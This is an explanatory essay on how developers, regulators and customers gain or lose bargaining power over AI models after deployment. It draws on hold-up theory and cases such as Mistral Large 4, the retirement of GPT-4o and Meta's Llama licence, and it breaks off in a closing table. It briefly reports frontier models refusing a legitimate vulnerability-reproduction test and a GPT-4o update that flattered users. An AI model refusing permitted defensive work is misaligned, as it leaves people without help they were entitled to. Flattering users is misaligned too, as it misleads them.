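# How developers and governments lose influence over an AI system once it is deployed

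## What do developers, governments and customers bargain over?

Companies that build advanced AI models bargain with governments, customers and outside testers over what people may do with those models, who may inspect them and who may switch them off. Some of this bargaining happens before a model is deployed, meaning put into use inside the company that built it, for chosen customers or for the public. The rest happens later, when copies may run on someone else's machines, competitors may sell something similar, and users may have arranged their work around the model. One claim is that influence over these conditions is greatest before deployment and falls afterwards. If so, a government or developer that leaves a condition for later may no longer be able to get it.

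### Why a finished model is easy to copy

A modern AI model consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Producing the weights is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes a first stage of training that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

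Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. The French developer Mistral (2025) trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, then released a compressed version that runs on a single machine with eight chips of an older type. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained its successor, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 chips over roughly two months. The weights of Large 4 take up about 1.06 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The software maker Unsloth's guide, *Mistral Large 4*, describes a heavily compressed copy of about 233 gigabytes that should fit on a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory. By Unsloth's own measure, that degree of compression keeps 91 percent of the original's accuracy.

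Copying a model's weights costs little, but running the model as a business is expensive. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost", which is an overstatement if that cost includes the hardware. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) estimated that a suitable eight-chip server rents for tens of thousands of dollars a month. To break even at Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), the server would have to produce about 17,000 tokens a second, day and night. The holder of a copy avoids the cost of training and needs no one's permission, but still has to pay for hardware. Most customers therefore have a good reason to keep buying from the developer even when the weights are free, and those who run their own copy are mostly paying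 for control.

A developer that is the only seller of some ability is unlikely to remain so for long, because the cluster needed to produce that ability also becomes more common over time. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size in a month.

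### The parties and the terms

The developer builds the model and, at the start, holds the only copy of the weights. A government can be both a regulator and a customer, and these roles can conflict. As a regulator, it may be able to attach legal conditions to a release. As a customer, it buys the model for its own offices or armed forces and may want as few conditions as possible on its own use. Other customers range from banks and hospitals to individual users. Outside evaluators (independent testers and auditors) examine models on behalf of the public, a regulator or the developer itself. They have no copy of the weights and depend on the developer or the law for access.

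Mistral's release of Large 4 in October 2026 involved most of these parties. On October 6 the company opened a public preview but held back the weights. For about three weeks, according to Mistral, cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities tested the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the publication of the weights on October 29. Mistral also saw governments as potential buyers and, as Franzen noted, was pitching the model as something they could run and customise on their own infrastructure.

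The disputes between such parties come down to seven terms.

| Term | What the parties have to settle |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | What the usage policy (the developer's contractual rules on what a model may be used for) allows, and who decides doubtful cases |
| Testing before release | Who tests, for how long, and whether a bad result can delay the release |
| Monitoring | Who sees how people use the model, and what follows when the use looks dangerous |
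| Updates | Who may change the model or its safeguards once it is running, and whether a customer may decline the change |
| Withdrawal | Who may cut off a user or retire the model, and with how much notice |
| Security of the weights | How well the holder of a copy must guard it, and against which attackers |
| Audits | Who may check the developer's models, records and practices, and who learns the results |

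The most open conflict is over permitted uses and withdrawal of access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers that keep their weights private often combine special training, programs that screen requests and answers, and enforcement of their usage policies. A customer with a legitimate purpose may see these safeguards as a defect. Mistral points to a test in which a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. Mistral's own model scored 82 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral adds that losing access to a model during a cyberattack can be a critical security risk. Mistral sells an alternative to these models, so its argument is partly a sales pitch, but refusals that stop attackers do also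 stop defenders who have to prove that a flaw exists.

Several of the other terms are hard to settle separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that monitoring a model's use requires covering every running copy, and suggests keeping the weights in a handful of physical locations with security that another party can verify. On that view, a government that concedes on the security of the weights has largely conceded on monitoring too. Testing is also tied to updates, because a test covers only the version that the testers had. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists pre-deployment government testing for national security risks as a possible safeguard, but also notes that developers alter their models' weights almost weekly.

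A developer and its government have much the same interest in preventing the theft of model weights. A thief gets the model's abilities without doing the research, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues can damage both the developer's business and its country's competitive position. The developer and government still disagree about how strict security should be and who should pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. Audits divide the parties more sharply, because auditors often need information that developers regard as trade secrets.

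### Leverage and the outside option

Whether one side gets its way on these terms depends on what the other would lose without a deal. Suppose a tenant asks a landlord to replace an old boiler before she signs the lease. The boiler costs 600 euros. If nobody else wants the flat, turning her away costs the landlord a month's rent of 1,000 euros, so it makes sense to buy the boiler. If a second applicant is ready to pay the same rent and live with the old boiler, the landlord loses nothing by turning the first applicant away, so she will not get a new one.

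Leverage is the ability to get terms from another party because that party would lose something by refusing them. The tenant lost hers because the landlord's outside option improved, even though nothing about her had changed. An outside option is what a party gets if the two sides reach no agreement. If a deal is worth *v* to the landlord and the outside option is worth *o*, the landlord will accept any term that costs less than *v* − *o*. That limit is 1,000 euros when there is no other applicant and zero when a second one is waiting.

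A customer's bargaining power over an AI developer depends on how good its alternatives are. A hospital that has no good substitute for one developer's model will accept a strict usage policy. Openly published models strengthen its position. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among their benefits less dependence on a small number of closed providers and the ability to work offline where sensitive data must stay on the premises. A customer may benefit from these models without downloading one if it can credibly threaten to switch. The threat is more credible when the open model is close in quality to the closed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, a gap that matters a great deal for some tasks and very little for others.

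A regulator's leverage usually comes from its power to delay or forbid a release. If the two sides can't agree, the developer can still launch in another country or keep the model for its own use. A regulator can also offer an incentive, as in Ball's proposal, which would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the model if they voluntarily accept oversight by a government-authorised private body. Evaluators have the least leverage because, if they withdraw, the developer suffers only to the extent that customers and regulators object to the missing test report.

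Leverage can also be used to obtain rights that remain after the leverage is gone. A tenant who could move out might use that threat to get a repair clause into the lease. Once the lease has a clause that a court will enforce, the tenant no longer has to threaten to leave. The equivalent for AI is an oversight right, an enforceable entitlement to test, inspect, monitor, restrict or stop an AI system. A developer has not granted an oversight right if it invites a ministry to test its model but is free not to do so next time. By that standard, few oversight rights existed at the end of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks during the year, but it described risk management as still largely voluntary, with a small number of regulatory regimes beginning to turn some practices into law.

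### Four forms of deployment

How much leverage survives deployment depends partly on where the model runs and who controls the machine. There are four main arrangements:

- Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without any release.
- Hosted access is deployment in which users send requests to a model running on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls.
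- Isolated deployment puts the model on a customer's closed network, where the developer cannot see or change it while it runs.
- Open weights are weights that the developer has published for anyone to download.

Cloud partners are important in hosted access because they own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity, for research and training as well as for serving customers, at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. A customer that wants a private copy of a model for its own staff needs a tiny fraction of that.

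A single model can pass through several of these forms, so "before deployment" is less precise than it sounds. Mistral Large 4 was available as a hosted preview for about three weeks before anyone could download it. This is an example of staged access, which means giving a model to growing groups of users in steps, with a decision at each step. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making a model more open only as its demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context allow. Developers also use their own models internally, and outsiders know little about that use. A regulator that starts to bargain when a company announces a product may therefore be starting when the model is already in use inside the company.

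### Whose influence falls, and when?

Influence is said to be greatest before deployment because, until release, everyone who wants the model must come to terms with the one company that has it. After release, some of them no longer need to. This reasoning fits open weights best, because websites can take down their copies but nobody can recall the ones that people have already saved.

The idea that developers lose influence after deployment fits hosted access much less well. The developer still runs the model, so long after the sale it can refuse a request, close an account or roll out a fix to every user at once. Deployment may even increase its leverage over a customer. A customer that has rebuilt its software around one model cannot recover that investment, and the developer can use this to press for better terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

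A regulator may have the most leverage before a model is released, when it can still threaten to block the release, but learn the most about the model afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world. The evidence that would justify a condition may therefore arrive only once the model is in wide use and the condition is harder to impose. If the government is also a customer, ordering the model off the market could disable its own offices.

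The claim may therefore be true of a regulator but not of a developer dealing with the same model. It may also be true when people download that model but not when they use it on the developer's own servers.

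## Why can a party's bargaining position weaken after it commits?

A customer that has rebuilt its software around one model is in a weaker bargaining position than when it signed, because it has spent money it cannot get back. A developer that has given a customer a copy of the weights is also in a weaker position, because it has handed over something it could have refused to supply. A regulator that lets a model go on sale may have done neither, yet a year later the developer may have less reason to accept its conditions. These three problems have different remedies.

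### Money that cannot be recovered

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) is the classic analysis of this problem. In its example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and covering its purchase price takes another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, the publisher can offer less. The next-best customer on the spot would pay only $3,500, so the owner will accept anything above that from the publisher. If there were no other customer nearby, the owner could still move the press elsewhere, where it would be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The owner would then accept anything above $2,500, the sum of that $1,000 and the $1,500 running cost.

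This is the hold-up problem, which arises when an investment is worth much less outside the relationship. It does not require a monopoly at the start. Dozens of press owners may have competed for the publisher's business, but only one has now installed a press. Klein and colleagues built on the work of the economist Oliver Williamson, who had described how the number of possible partners shrinks once a contract is under way.

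People who expect to get worse terms once they have invested do not invest, which hurts the other party too. Suppose a developer could build a special version of its model for one ministry. The work would cost 60 and the result would be worth 100, so the two sides together would gain 40. They cannot yet describe the finished system well enough to fix a price, so they leave it until later. By then the developer has spent the 60, and the two bargain over the whole 100. If they are equally good at bargaining and neither gets anything without a deal, each takes 50, and the developer loses 10. A developer that expects this does not build the special version, so the two sides miss out on the gain of 40.

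The developer does better if it can sell the work elsewhere. If another buyer would pay *r* for the special version, the developer and the ministry are bargaining only over the remaining 100 − *r*. The developer gets *r* + (100 − *r*)/2, or 50 + *r*/2, and breaks even when *r* is 20. Most of what a developer spends on a leading model easily meets this condition, because the developer can sell access to the same weights to thousands of other customers. A single customer can therefore hold up a developer only over work that nobody else wants, such as fitting the model to one ministry's closed network.

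The ministry could also pay part of the cost at the start. If each side puts in 30 and later takes 50, each gains 20 and the project goes ahead. Businesses found this solution long before economists described the problem. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) recalled asking American businessmen in 1932 how they dealt with equipment that was useful to only one customer. They told him that the customer could buy the equipment, even if it stood in the supplier's factory.

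### What the contract leaves out

A contract that settled everything in advance would prevent hold-up, provided that a court enforced it quickly. Real contracts are what economists call incomplete, meaning that they do not say what happens in every situation that may arise. In 1902, for example, a man named Henry rented a flat from Krell, its owner, to watch the coronation procession of Edward VII. The king fell ill and the procession did not take place, but the two had not agreed what should happen in that case. The court thought that they could not have had a cancellation in mind, yet Lloyd's of London had been insuring people against one, as Brooks (2020) points out in *The holdup game*.

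Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that when a contract does not settle a decision about an asset, the asset's owner makes it. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants a second print run, which the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print. The owner holds what Grossman and Hart call residual rights of control, which cover every decision about the asset that the contract has not given to someone else.

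Their model has two dates. At the first, both parties invest without knowing exactly what they will need from each other. At the second, the situation is clear and they can bargain without cost, so they always make the decision that is best for them jointly. The second print run goes ahead whoever owns the press, as long as it is worth more than it costs. Ownership changes only who gets the larger share of the gain. But each party can foresee its share, and the one that expects less will invest less at the first date. So it is best to give ownership to the party whose investment matters more, even though the other will then invest less.

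An AI contract is bound to have gaps of this kind, because the parties cannot list every use of a system whose abilities they are still discovering. A developer that runs the model itself can block any use the contract does not mention. If the model runs on the customer's closed network, the developer must first find out about the use and then persuade or compel the customer to stop. The licence may state that the weights still belong to the developer, but the customer owns its copy in the sense used by Grossman and Hart, who virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control.

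Control also lets a party make narrower threats. Hart and Moore (1988) observe in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* that a firm's owner can dismiss one worker, while an outsider who buys the firm's services can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Similarly, a developer that hosts its model can block one account or one kind of request. A customer that objects to one refusal can only threaten to cancel the service, and the developer may not believe the threat because cancelling would hurt the customer so much.

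A promise by the developer to use this power sparingly is hard to make binding. Residual rights cover decisions that nobody could specify beforehand, so, as Grossman and Hart note, an owner cannot commit itself to intervene only in selected cases. If the developer promises to cut a hospital off only in an emergency, the hospital has to trust the developer's idea of an emergency.

### Handing over the thing itself

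A developer that has handed over a copy of its weights loses leverage because the customer can keep running the copy even if the two never reach another agreement. Refunding the press owner's money would end the hold-up, but a refund would not help the developer, which may already have been paid in full and made a good profit.

Suppose a model is worth 100 to a customer with no alternative. Before delivery, the customer will accept any terms that cost it less than 100. After delivery, it can keep using its copy without agreeing to anything further, and that is worth nearly 100 as long as it has the hardware and staff to run the model. The developer can then get almost nothing by threatening to withhold that version. Sharing the costs at the start does not help with an irreversible transfer like this one. The developer has to secure its terms before it delivers, or keep back something the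 customer will want later. New versions, security fixes and technical help can all serve this purpose, but only while the customer cannot get equally good ones from a rival.

Hosted access involves no such transfer. A regulator's approval is somewhere in between. The law may allow the regulator to withdraw it, but withdrawal achieves little if the developer has already published the weights.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

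A regulator's bargaining position can weaken after it approves a launch because the developer may grow stronger. Suppose a developer proposes to launch now and accept inspections in a year. It needs the regulator's approval when it makes this promise, but a year later it may have millions of users who would protest against a shutdown and enough revenue for a long court case. Even if the developer intends to keep its word, the regulator has to consider what the developer would lose by breaking it.

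*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) analyses the same difficulty between states. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer. But if one state is becoming stronger, it will later be able to demand more than it has promised to accept. The other state can see this and may attack while it still has the advantage. Both would gain from a reliable guarantee, but as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that any guarantee would be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

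The condition for war in the simplest case is short. Let *d* be the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys, and let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting until the balance has changed, and the right side is what the fighting destroys. If war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, the declining state attacks when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. This can happen even if neither state is mistaken about the other.

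A regulator can refuse or delay approval while it still has the power to do so. Delay is wasteful if the model is useful, because the public has to wait for it. By Powell's reasoning, a regulator that expects to lose only a little influence after approval should approve the model and keep negotiating. One that expects a large and sudden loss has a reason to withhold approval, even though both sides would prefer an early launch with a promise the regulator could trust. More thorough testing would not remove that reason, because the regulator is worried about the developer's future incentives, not about what the model can do.

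The speed of the change also matters. Powell discusses a model by James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. If each small concession shifts the military balance only slightly, the two never fight. Bargaining can break down when one concession shifts the balance abruptly, as when a state gives up a mountain pass, although Powell finds that the shift must be fairly large if war is costly. Staged access is closer to the gradual case, and publishing the weights is like giving up the pass. But even in the gradual case, the weaker state avoids war only by conceding a little more each time, and a regulator that agrees to every small extension of access could lose its influence in the same way.

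Unlike states, regulators and developers have courts above them that can enforce their commitments. A regulator can write its condition into a licence before approving the model, and a court can then hold the developer to it. The government's own promises are harder to enforce. Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind another among the reasons parties cannot commit themselves. A developer that accepts strict inspections in return for a promise of no further rules risks a later government demanding more, as foreign mining companies do when they rely on a host government's promises.

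### When a customer keeps to a usage limit

After delivering a model, a developer needs the customer to keep following the usage policy. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over terms of this kind in 2026. The customer's decision to comply depends on what it would gain by breaking a limit, how likely the developer is to find out, and the consequences of being caught.

Suppose, for illustration, that a customer gains 10 by breaking a usage limit. If the developer catches it, the customer pays a penalty of 40 and loses access to future versions, which are worth 30 more to it than a rival's. A customer who is caught therefore loses 70 in total. If *p* is the chance of detection, the expected loss is 70*p*, and the customer keeps to the limit only if 70*p* is greater than 10, which requires *p* to exceed 10/70, or about 14 percent.

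Suppose the developer would detect 10 percent of violations on a customer's isolated network and 90 percent on its own servers. If a rival catches up, the developer's future versions are no longer worth anything extra, and the loss from being caught falls from 70 to 40.

| Deployment and competition | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Gain from breaking the limit | Does the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
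| Isolated, developer ahead | 10% | 7 | 10 | No |
| Hosted, developer ahead | 90% | 63 | 10 | Yes |
| Isolated, rival has caught up | 10% | 4 | 10 | No |
| Hosted, rival has caught up | 90% | 36 | 10 | Yes |

In these four cases, the outcome depends on the chance of detection, not on the developer's lead. The lead would matter if that chance were between 14 and 25 percent. The rival's progress raises the chance needed to enforce a limit from 14 to 25 percent, so a limit backed by a 20 percent chance would hold at first and then fail. On the isolated network, a fairly weak oversight right could be enough while the developer is still ahead. If a right to inspect some of the customer's records raised the chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent, the expected loss would be 10.5 and the customer would do better to comply. Without inspection, the penalty would have to rise from 40 to more than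 70 to make compliance the better choice.

The penalty works only if somebody enforces it, and a developer may hesitate to sue a government or may be unable to prove in open court what happened on a secret network. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) studies agreements with no outside enforcer, in which a party stops cooperating if and only if it gains more by stopping now than it expects to gain from continuing. Without the penalty, the customer in the example stands to lose only the 30, so the chance of detection has to be above a third. On the developer's own servers, it is still well above that. Once the rival catches up, the customer no longer stands to lose the 30 either, and even certain detection gives it no reason to comply. A developer that hosts the model can then still block the forbidden use directly, but one that has delivered a copy cannot.

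Businesses nevertheless routinely make agreements that no one can practically enforce. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that firms very rarely resort to legal sanctions and mostly rely on the other side's wish for future orders. This works only if one party offers the other a continuing benefit worth more than the gain from cheating once. In the example, the developer provides that benefit by staying ahead of its rivals.

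This arrangement works only if both sides expect to keep doing business. If they know which deal will be their last, cheating in that deal loses them no later business. Since they can't trust each other in the last deal, they can't in the one before it either, and so on back to the first. A customer that is sure of switching to an equally good rival next year is already in its last period with its current developer. Klein and colleagues suggest two remedies: a third party that can punish cheating, or a reputation that is valuable in dealings with everyone else. A government known for breaking usage limits might find that other developers refuse to sell to it, so it would still lose something by cheating even if a rival's model were just as good. But this works only if other developers care about the violations, and a company such as Mistral, which sells to customers whose requests other models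 refuse, may see a chance to win the government's business instead.

### How the developer can squeeze the customer

The same arithmetic applies if the parties in the first example are reversed. A hospital spends 60 on rebuilding its records system around one developer's model, and the result is worth 100. At the next renewal, the developer asks for half of that value. If the hospital agrees, it loses 10 on the project. The developer could instead demand a stricter usage policy or the right to inspect the hospital's logs, and the hospital would agree to any terms less burdensome than moving to another model. The hospital's dependence also makes it harder for a regulator to order the model off the market, because the order would hurt the hospital as well as the developer.

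Klein and colleagues saw the same two-way risk with the printing press. The owner might claim that the press had broken down or that maintenance had become expensive, to get more than the agreed $5,500. A clear contract would not fully protect a newspaper, because it can't wait for a judge while its press stands idle. They suggest that this is one reason newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can send their work to any printer in the country, generally do not. AI customers face a similar choice. A hospital or an army may want its own copy of a model because it can't put up with an interruption, while a company that uses the model to draft reports can.

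A customer can also protect itself more cheaply by keeping a second model ready or making its software work with several models. Klein and colleagues count such precautions among the real costs of hold-up, because the customer would not otherwise need them. They also reduce any influence the developer would have had over how the customer uses the model. A government that wants developers to police their customers therefore has a reason to dislike these precautions, even though it would take them itself as a customer.

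### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

The most famous example of hold-up in economics, Fisher Body's alleged exploitation of General Motors, probably did not happen. In 1919 General Motors bought 60 percent of Fisher, which made closed car bodies, and signed a ten-year contract to buy most of its car bodies from Fisher at cost plus 17.6 percent. It bought the rest of the company in 1926. According to Klein and colleagues, Fisher took advantage of the contract when demand rose. They write that General Motors thought the price was too high, that Fisher refused to put its plants next to the General Motors assembly plants, and that General Motors found the arrangement intolerable by 1924.

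Coase checked the records and found that the body plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 did stand near General Motors plants. He also found no evidence for the later claim that Fisher used wasteful methods because every extra dollar of cost earned it another 17.6 cents. The Fisher brothers held senior posts at General Motors by then, which they would hardly have kept if they had been cheating it. *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) also concluded that hold-up did not cause the purchase, and *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) described a relationship of trust.

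Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, defends a different version of the Fisher example. He accepts that the new plants of 1922 to 1924 were next to General Motors factories, but argues that Fisher could get better terms by threatening not to build there. General Motors had promised to buy its bodies from Fisher so that Fisher could invest safely. In Klein's view, that promise put Fisher in a position to hold up General Motors.

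The contract did not say where new plants should go or who should pay for them. According to Brooks, General Motors financed three of the six plants built next to Chevrolet factories in those years, and Fisher financed the other three. Klein counts this as a hold-up, while Brooks sees two companies sharing an unforeseen cost. Brooks had worked for Coase on the case and is not a neutral judge, but his reading fits the contract better. Fisher was free to sell to other carmakers and would have lost some of that business by moving away from Detroit. The contract also allowed General Motors to order bodies elsewhere or build its own plants if Fisher could not supply what it needed.

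According to Brooks, both sides of the dispute accepted that hold-up is possible and disagreed only about how much it matters in practice. Coase thought that long-term contracts and the wish for future business were usually enough to prevent it. He pointed to A. O. Smith, which made car frames and worked harmoniously with General Motors for decades, even though much of its equipment was useful only to General Motors. A developer that could exploit its customers' dependence may likewise decide not to, because it wants to sell them the next model. That gives some reassurance to a hospital that will be buying for years, but less to a regulator, which buys nothing from the developer and so has no future orders to withhold.

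The problem can remain even after a company buys its supplier outright. In Freeland's account, as Brooks retells it, the Fisher brothers held up General Motors as employees after the merger. General Motors owned the plants by then but still needed the brothers' skills. Similarly, a customer with its own copy of the weights can run the model for as long as it likes, but it needs the developer's researchers to build the next one.

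## What can a developer still change after each form of deployment?

A developer's power after deployment depends mainly on who controls the computer that runs the model. A developer that runs the model itself can see how people use it, refuse requests, change the model, withdraw it and enforce its terms of use in court. A developer that has published the weights can only enforce its terms, and only against people it can find and sue. Resale through a cloud company and delivery to a closed network fall in between.

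### Hosted access

A developer can replace a model overnight if it runs on the developer's own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reversed the update, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, and users did not have to install anything. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen.

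Companies that build a model into their own products depend on the developer in the same way. Their software reaches the model through an API, a channel for requests from other programs. OpenAI announces in advance when it will shut down an API model and promises to email affected customers. From the shutdown date, requests that name the retired version return an error, according to the technical site Private DevOps.

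A developer that hosts its model still has incomplete control over how people use it. The developer sees the words of a request but not the purpose, so it may not be able to tell whether a question about a software flaw comes from the company that wrote the software or from a thief. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. Under some business contracts, the developer does not keep the customer's text, so it cannot search that text later for a pattern of misuse. Programs that screen requests stop many attacks, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes them as unlikely to stop every one. Closing an account leaves the user with any text or code the model has already produced.

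The developer may also hesitate to use its power, because withdrawing a popular model angers the people who pay for it.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the model menu. One user's *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* says that customer support had promised in writing on 22 June that no existing model would disappear.

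OpenAI gave way within days. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported on 11 August that the model was back for paying users. *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) says Altman announced the restoration in a post on 12 August. *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* (VentureBeat) adds that paying users no longer had to change a setting to find the model, and that Altman pledged "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

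Some of the protesters had made the kind of investment that leads to hold-up. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building their work routines around its answers. One called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Others missed its manner. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and found both practical and emotional reasons for keeping the model, along with complaints about how OpenAI had made the decision. People who use such a hashtag are mostly campaigners, so the posts are evidence of why they cared, but not of how many other users agreed.

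On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It argued that newer models had more adjustable personalities and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes people on the free plan, who could not choose the model, the share among users who could was higher. With several hundred million users in total, 0.1 percent would still be several hundred thousand people. Under the same announcement, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April. On 17 February OpenAI also removed the API version that had been kept in line with the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, though an older fixed version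 stayed available.

This time the protests did not bring the model back to ChatGPT. In August many subscribers had been ready to cancel at once, and OpenAI could easily satisfy them by restoring the old model. By February fewer people used it and the substitutes had improved, so OpenAI had less to lose by refusing. Protesting won users about six more months with the model and some influence over the design of later ones, but no enforceable right. OpenAI had promised "plenty of notice" before retiring the model and gave 15 days.

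A developer that wanted to withdraw a model for safety reasons could meet the same resistance. OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance on the chatbot among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so some users were asking the company to bring back qualities it saw partly as a fault. OpenAI could technically have refused these requests from the first day, but it chose not to.

### Resale through a cloud company

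Many businesses rent models from Amazon, Microsoft or Google rather than from the developer. The model then runs on the cloud company's computers, and the cloud company usually deals directly with the customer. Amazon, for instance, has told users of Bedrock, its model rental service, that the models' developers cannot see their requests or the answers. Those developers may have to rely on Amazon to notice misuse.

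The cloud company can also retire a model on a different date than the developer does. Microsoft publishes its own retirement dates for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, and warns that it retires some models without first limiting them to existing customers. When OpenAI shuts down a model on its own service, Azure customers may have more or less time to switch than OpenAI's direct customers. Whether OpenAI could insist on an earlier date depends on its contract with Microsoft.

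A developer still has considerable influence over a model hosted by a cloud company. The cloud company can block requests, close accounts and, if its contracts allow, read requests. These are all the powers the developer would have if it hosted the model itself, but it has to persuade or oblige the cloud company to use them. The cloud company has a reason to cooperate because it wants the developer's next model. However, it also earns money from the customers it would have to cut off, and each company may assume that the other is monitoring them.

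### Isolated deployment

When a model runs on a customer's closed network, the developer learns how it is used only if the customer shares its records or lets an inspector in. The developer can prepare an improved version or a safety fix, but the customer decides whether to install it. In 2026, a US court examined this kind of arrangement in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

A model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them inside the closed network until someone alters it. The customer's engineers can retrain the model if the developer delivered the weights as ordinary files, but changing it is much harder if the weights came inside a sealed system that only lets staff type in questions. The developer could also build in a lock that stops the model when a licence key expires, which would restore some power to withdraw it. A customer that chose isolation because it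 needs uninterrupted service has good reason to refuse such a lock, and the developer would have to bargain for it before delivery.

The developer is in a better position legally than technically. It knows who the customer is and has a signed contract, so it can sue for any breach it can detect and prove.

### Open weights and their licences

Once people have downloaded published weights, the developer cannot see their requests, refuse them, install a fix or take the copies back. Ball notes that the developer of such a model often, though not always, cannot monitor its use. The developer can still monitor people who use the model on its own servers and close their accounts, but a user it shuts out can take the published weights to another hosting company.

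The licence still applies to a downloaded copy. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, has a usage policy that forbids military use and espionage. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Meta may end the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model. Disputes under the licence go to the courts of California.

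Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a military tool intended for gathering and processing intelligence, on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. The researchers, some of whom worked at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had described the tool in a paper that June. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy. It also doubted that the tool was very capable, since the researchers had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues. A few days later Meta announced that it would let American government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for national security work.

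Meta does not appear to have sued anyone over ChatBIT in the two years since. A California judgment would achieve little against a Chinese military institute, which could keep its copy and has no obvious business with Meta to lose. The licence is more useful against large companies that have assets in the United States and lawyers who check licence terms. These include companies that host open models for thousands of customers, so a licence can also have some indirect effect on smaller users.

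It is also legally unclear whether a developer can enforce a licence against a person who gets the weights from someone else, since that person may never have agreed to it. The developer would then probably have to rely on copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, because a computer, not a human author, produces them. Some developers do not try to control use. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows any use.

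| Form of deployment | See use | Refuse a request | Change the model | Withdraw it | Enforce terms in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Yes, within the limits of privacy terms | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, though customers may leave | Yes, but closing an account is usually quicker |
| Resold through a cloud company | Often only with the cloud company's help | Through the cloud company, or by training the model to refuse | By supplying a new version | As its contract with the cloud company allows | Partly, often through the cloud company's own contract |
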